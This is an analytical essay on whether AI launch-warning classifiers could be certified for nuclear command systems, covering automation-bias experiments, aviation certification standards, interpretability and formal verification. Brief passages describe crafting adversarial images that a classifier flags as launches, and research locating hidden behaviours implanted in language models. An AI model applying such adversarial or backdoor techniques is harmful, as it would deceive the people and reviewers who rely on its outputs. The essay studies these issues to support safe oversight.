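If officials considered a missed attack ten times as harmful as a false alarm, silence would be better only while the odds of a real attack were below 1 to 10. The odds are far below that on an ordinary day, but they might be higher in a war between nuclear-armed states if other sensors were also reporting launches. A designer cannot choose the safe output in advance if it depends on events outside the system.

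M also depends on nuclear posture. It would be smaller for a country that planned to wait for detonations before retaliating, so silence would more often be a reasonable default for that country.

"Classifier unavailable" is the best of the three because it doesn't commit the officers to an answer. A monitor could safely display it whenever the classifier crashed or received impossible data, provided the conventional displays were already running and the officers were used to working without the flag. This is safe only because the classifier is advisory. If a launch procedure required the flag, losing the classifier would stop a valid order.

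A monitor can also add information without overriding anything. A few lines of conventional code could work out whether sunlight might be reflecting off clouds, given the positions of the sun and the satellite, and mark a flag as a possible reflection. Reviewers could check that code in the usual way. The code should still leave the flag on the screen, since an enemy could also launch at that time of day.

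### Experiments on how people use advice

Handing the problem to officers helps only if they give the classifier's advice the right amount of weight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good output. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles, and an organizational habit of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

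*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds under a limit of seven or ten seconds, with part of the aircraft hidden.

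In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was correct. In a smaller share of rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

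When they received advice, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. For AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. The predicted rate, with other characteristics held at their averages, was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a middling amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The description of the AI mattered less. Calling it extensively tested raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points, while harder rounds raised it by 3.5.

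Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice from a system that has passed extensive tests. So the experiment shows what makes people more willing to accept advice, but it is weaker evidence that they accept too much.

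In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison was limited to AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

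| Result | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer despite correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
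| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group did. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, AI background and attitudes to AI. They think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The groups also took part three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

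For an examiner, 8.3% is a more useful figure than 3.9% because it describes what happens when the machine is wrong. It probably still understates the problem, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice ones, about one in nine of those who started out right switched to the wrong answer. The earlier risk model assumed that operators fail to stop one in 100 false alarms. If they failed to stop 8.3% of them, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch in that example would rise from one in ten million to about one in 1.2 million.

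The figures for algorithm aversion look alarming but are hard to interpret. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

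The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which is sensible if the testing was good. But nuclear certification would be a very strong endorsement, and it might make officers less willing to question the classifier in the rare cases when it was wrong. A good record could have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

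### What the experiments leave open

Unlike these participants, officers on warning duty would have minutes instead of seconds, colleagues to consult and years of training, all of which might help. They would also be under far more stress and would have seen the classifier be right thousands of times. A 12-minute survey that cadets took for a tiny amount of course credit cannot recreate either condition.

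The experiments also tested only one kind of error, acting on wrong advice. Participants had no opportunity to overlook something because the machine failed to alert them. An officer using the classifier would make that second kind of error if he or she stopped studying the raw images and missed a launch that it failed to flag.

A better experiment would put serving officers in a realistic simulator and compare their reports with and without the classifier, but it would have to be large. Suppose officers wrongly report an attack in 5% of ambiguous cases without the classifier, and a false flag raises this to 6%. An experiment would need about 8,000 trials with the flag and 8,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The main comparison used 516 trials from the cadets. The officers would also start to expect false alarms after the first few dozen.

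A smaller study could still detect a large effect. If false flags raised the rate from 5% to 20%, fewer than 100 trials of each kind would probably reveal it. That would be enough to reject a bad display or training program, though not to show that a good one adds almost no risk.

### Shanahan's argument about belief

The experiments and the four conditions both concern a person who knows a machine is giving advice. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sees a larger danger in AI systems outside nuclear command. In a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, he argued that they would influence nuclear decisions indirectly, possibly without the decision-makers knowing. These systems include intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and the language models staff use to prepare assessments.

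An intelligence summary written partly by a language model might wrongly state that an adversary is moving its missiles out of their bases. A second AI tool, trained to find vehicles in satellite photographs, might seem to confirm this by mistaking trucks for launchers. When the launch classifier then raises a false alarm, the officers check it against the intelligence and find that the two are consistent. The classifier has no path to a weapon and no procedure requires its output, but the sources meant to be independent of it also contain AI errors.

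Reviewers would have trouble finding such connections. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many others feed into them. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. Lin describes an even more distant connection, in which an AI with authority over conventional attacks disables satellites that also serve an adversary's nuclear forces. The adversary could see this as preparation for a nuclear strike, even though the AI had no role in nuclear command.

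Shanahan went further on September 11, 2026, saying in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", speeding up decisions and increasingly taking actions on people's behalf. He thinks the most advanced models increase automation bias and also bring a risk of "epistemic capture", which he called more insidious. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to choose war.

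This argument rests mostly on plausible cases. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The experiments offer a little indirect support. Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, where one of the aircraft's identifying features could be completely hidden, leaving them unable to check the advice themselves. A commander reading a summary is in much the same position, because the commander can't see the evidence behind it.

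Shanahan recommends that national security leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This could become a checkable condition, and an examiner could extend it to every source on the officers' display, with a label showing whether a learned component had produced or altered the source. But labels can get lost when one analyst's summary becomes another's source, and Shanahan expects some AI output to reach nuclear planners without attribution.

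### The case for limited advisory use

Keeping AI out of warning altogether would also carry risks, since officers make mistakes without it. Scharre and Depp argued in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk, if properly implemented, by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. The Federation of American Scientists expects that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give decision-makers more time. Procedure would affect whether they used that time to deliberate. If the classifier saved two minutes but a new rule made the reporting deadline two minutes earlier, the officers would have no extra time.

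Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues for a more ambitious use in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Commanders would consult models that predict how an adversary might respond to an attack. In a hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and the model predicts a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this prediction as one input, and humans would keep all authority over what to do. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

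Peters's model would be hard to test. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that the chance of a strike on Hawaii is no more than 2% would take about 150 comparable crises without one, and no past crisis is really comparable. Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging intent because of this lack of data. A launch classifier, by contrast, can be tested on thousands of recorded launches. Peters's model could satisfy the condition about paths to a weapon as easily as the classifier does, but commanders would have little to compare its percentages with except the opinions of other experts, who disagree.

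Other advisory uses are much easier to check. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable, with minimal risk, in warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific discovery. Lin suggests using AI to predict which parts need replacement, where an error might cause only minor inconvenience. Agahi describes a use closer to launch warning, in which AI looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. Technicians could then inspect the sensor to learn whether the AI was right, giving an examiner a steady supply of test results. Even this tool would need limits on both missed malfunctions and false reports of them, because a false report could lead officers to dismiss a real attack.

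## Inspecting a trained network as code is inspected

A learned component that can affect a critical signal is no longer advisory, so reviewers would have to judge it as they judge other critical software. The ten-line arming check is unusually easy to inspect because a reviewer can list all eight of its cases. Weapon software is much longer, and people overlook mistakes when they read long programs. A fair comparison between inspecting code and inspecting a trained network has to account for how many mistakes reviewers miss in code.

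### How much code reviewers miss

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM published one of the first measurements of how well inspection finds errors. When an insurance company tried his formal inspection method on a program of about 4,400 lines, inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors discovered during development, and testing found the rest. In an experiment published by Victor Basili and Richard Selby in 1987, professional programmers found more faults by reading code than by either of two testing methods. These results support reading code but would not justify relying on it alone, and the Air Force's reviewers also run the software.

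Such percentages leave out any error that nobody has found yet. Reviewers can estimate how many remain by working separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 defects and another finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first one's 24, or two-thirds. If that reviewer finds two-thirds of all defects, the program has

20 ÷ (2/3) = 30

defects. The two lists contain 28 different ones, so about two remain. This assumes that the reviewers miss defects independently. If some defects are hard for everyone to see, the true number is higher.

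Software can also fail when engineers have considered the right line of code. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its guidance software tried to store a number in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. According to the inquiry board, the engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow in this way. They protected only four, believing that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the other three small. They had written the software for Ariane 4, which picked up less horizontal speed early in flight. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

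The main problem with the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software was its requirements. The software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor and contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The code largely did what its designers intended, but they had let it rely on one sensor at a time. A reviewer who compared the code with its requirements could have approved it.

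### What a network cannot offer a reviewer

Code review is still valuable because it connects a program's behaviour to its requirements. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers link each requirement to the code that meets it, and the code back to the requirements. Tambon and colleagues mention one of the standard's testing criteria, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision affects the result. For the ten-line check, this takes four of the eight cases: the one where all three conditions hold, and the three where exactly one fails. If a programmer had left out the self-test, the case where only the self-test fails would give the wrong answer.

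That kind of criterion is nearly useless for the launch-flagging classifier. Classifying a single image runs every multiplication in the program, so one test exercises all the code. Testers could instead try to exercise the 100 units. In many networks, a unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is either on or off for a given image. The classifier would then have up to 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of active units, and no requirement specifies what any of them should do. A presentation on a draft aviation standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes machine-developed low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

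A reviewer can also show that some behaviour will never happen. For example, no input to the ten-line check permits arming without consent. A reviewer can prove a few similar statements about the classifier, such as that its score always stays between 0 and 1. But nobody can show that it never flags a meaningless image, and it probably does flag some. Anyone who has the weights can adapt the training procedure to adjust an image's pixels instead of the weights, raising the score a little at each step. This often produces an image that the classifier flags as a launch, though a person sees only noise.

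The US Federal Aviation Administration has explored more general criteria that might suit learned components. As Tambon and colleagues describe them, the intended behaviour must be right, the system must carry it out, and anything beyond what that behaviour requires must have no unacceptable effect on safety. The last criterion resembles the Air Force's demand that software perform its authorized functions "and nothing else". A reviewer can search code for a function that no requirement calls for, but the classifier has no surplus part to examine because the same weights produce its right and wrong answers. Tambon and colleagues also found the criteria hard to enforce without a clear checklist.

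When reviewers do find a defect in code, it has a location. After the Ariane 5 accident, engineers could identify the conversion that failed and protect it. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, explain why this is harder for a trained model. They belong to a working group from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other organizations, and they distinguish three sources of error. Applied to the classifier, these are:

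- No network of this design may be able to separate launches from everything else.
- The training images are only a sample of what the sensor will see.
- Training may have stopped at weights that are not the best available.

An engineer cannot easily tell which of these caused a particular missed launch. Retraining on that image would change most of the weights, and the retrained network may give wrong answers on images it previously got right. Rerunning earlier tests would catch some of these mistakes, but reviewers could not check only the part that changed, as they often can with a corrected program.

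### Aviation's attempt to replace code-level objectives

Civil aviation has made the most progress in working out what to require instead. In September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that a learned component's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. The agency's approach, called learning assurance, applies the discipline of software certification to the data, the training process and the results, all of which engineers can inspect.

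Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to each program's requirements to the code, then up the other side, testing each level against its requirements. A 2020 project by EASA and the company Daedalean produced a W-shaped version for neural networks. In the first half of the W, engineers specify and collect the data, train the model and verify what it has learned. In the second half, they convert the model to the form that will run on the aircraft, verify it again, and check the whole against the original requirements.

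The table shows roughly how this could work for the launch classifier.

| Objective for code | Counterpart for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Each requirement leads to code that meets it | Each requirement leads to a set of images and a target, such as a maximum miss rate through cloud |
| Tests exercise every part of the program | Tests cover every condition in the declared operating domain, such as season, sun angle and cloud |
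| The installed program matches the reviewed source | The classifier gives the same scores on the operational computer as it did after training |
| A correction goes back through review | Engineers record the change to the data, retrain and repeat the tests |

An examiner could check all of this, and it would probably expose careless work. A developer who had to list the operating conditions might discover that the training set contained no launches at dawn. But the number of combinations of conditions grows faster than the data. Dividing each of five conditions into four bands gives 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, so 3,000 recorded launches would provide only about three for each, even if they were spread evenly. If the network detects all three, the examiner can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate for that combination is below about 63%.

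SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a full standard. Their draft treats one or more models and the associated data processing as a single bounded unit with its own development process. It covers only supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service, and leaves information security and human factors to later work. The August 2025 presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under that definition, the examiner still has to choose an error rate and test for it, though with much better records of where the model came from.

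SAE International and EUROCAE also do not allow developers to use the draft's process above level C. Aviation grades software from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. Level C generally applies where a failure would reduce safety margins or add significantly to the crew's workload. For large airliners, the maximum allowed probability of a failure condition of that severity is about one in 100,000 per flight hour, compared with one in a billion for a catastrophic one.

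An arming function would clearly belong at level A, where even the people writing rules for learned components in aircraft would not yet accept a learned component. The launch classifier, used as a warning aid, is harder to place. An official might argue for level C because officers have other sensors, but a false alarm at the wrong moment could contribute to something far worse than a heavier workload. The standard also relies on an earlier, ordinary hazard assessment to set the severity, and for launch warning that assessment would depend on the same uncertain human responses as a risk model.

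Neither the standard nor the European rules are final. The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal in November 2025. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and one of its stated aims is to maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA released a draft of new technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation,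 in which people may have little or no part in real-time operation.

### Reading the weights

Learning assurance avoids the need to interpret a network's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to interpret them by working out what the parts of a network respond to and how those parts combine to produce an answer. If they succeeded completely, reviewers could inspect a trained network much as they inspect code.

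The launch classifier would be an easy place to begin. Each of its 100 units has one weight per pixel, so a reviewer can arrange a unit's 4,096 weights in a 64-by-64 grid and view them as a picture. A bright patch surrounded by a dark ring would mean that the unit responds to a hot spot on a cooler background. Other pictures might look like noise. A more capable classifier would also have several layers, and units in the later layers would have no such simple picture because they respond to combinations of earlier units.

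Larger networks have seemed much harder to read because many of their units, called neurons, appear to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts together, so researchers would have to untangle a network before studying it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputed this. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata offers the broader argument, that networks are mostly readable as they stand, as a working hypothesis.

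This is encouraging for image classifiers in particular. It suggests that officials could require developers to use a design whose neurons people can interpret, just as the Air Force requires programming practices that make code easy to audit. But knowing what each neuron responds to is still some way from knowing what the network will do. Suppose the launch classifier raises a flag when its final total exceeds 5. A unit that detects hot spots contributes 4.0 for a burning oil well, which is not enough. Thirty other units, each of which responds faintly to something harmless, contribute 0.04 apiece:

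4.0 + 30 × 0.04 = 5.2

The classifier raises a false alarm even though a reviewer could have labeled every unit sensibly. To rule out such an alarm, the reviewer would have to know how strongly all the units can respond at once to any image the sensor might produce.

Reading a network is more useful for rejecting it than for approving it. If a unit responded to a visual artefact that appeared only in simulated launches, an examiner would have good reason to reject the classifier. Finding no such unit would be much weaker evidence for approving it. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has made a similar point about looking for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. He is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

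The same methods might help reviewers look for sabotage, as the surety rules require. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of language models before and after further training that gave some of the models hidden behaviours. The comparison helped an auditor find them. Reviewers could do something similar with a retrained launch classifier if they trusted the previous version, but if a saboteur had corrupted the original training data, they would have no clean version to compare.

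Shone and Dunlap also examined attempts to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from models. Most of the methods they tested appeared only to hide it. An examiner should be similarly suspicious when a developer claims to have removed a fault from a classifier by adjusting its weights, because the fault may only have stopped appearing in the tests.

The most experienced teams have become less ambitious about complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to research that could help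 safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic uses these tools in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These teams study language models much larger than the launch classifier, so their difficulties do not show that a small network is unreadable. Lindsey also gives reasons for the change besides difficulty, including the need to investigate models that have already misbehaved. Still, a nuclear examiner would ask for more than a second line of defence, because code review is one of the main reasons for trusting weapon software. No interpretability team has offered its methods for that role.

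### What a mathematical proof covers

Mathematical verification can establish some facts about a network without anyone understanding its weights. For an image classifier, the usual property is that changing each pixel of one particular image by up to a fixed amount will not alter the answer. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of 300 units for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and later tools have handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters, so the launch classifier is probably small enough. The collision-avoidance networks had five inputs, such as distance and speed, so engineers could state real requirements in terms of them. Nobody can do that for 4,096 pixels, so a proof about the launch classifier would have to start from an image that someone had already labelled. If each pixel may vary by two brightness levels in either direction, the proof covers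 about 10^2863 nearly identical images. A launch seen through cloud, or a new missile with a different exhaust, would lie far outside that set. The proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right, so a classifier that answered "no launch" to every image would pass for any image and any amount of change.

Proofs about ordinary software can go further because programmers can often write down what a program should do. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making such proofs feasible at a much larger scale. Reviewers would not need to trust the model that wrote a proof, since a small conventional program can check each step. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools in aviation, where a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. AI might therefore be used in nuclear surety sooner to prove properties of readable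 arming code than to replace any of it. Such proofs would catch mistakes that human reviewers miss, but they would not reveal that a requirement itself was wrong, as it was for the 737 MAX software.
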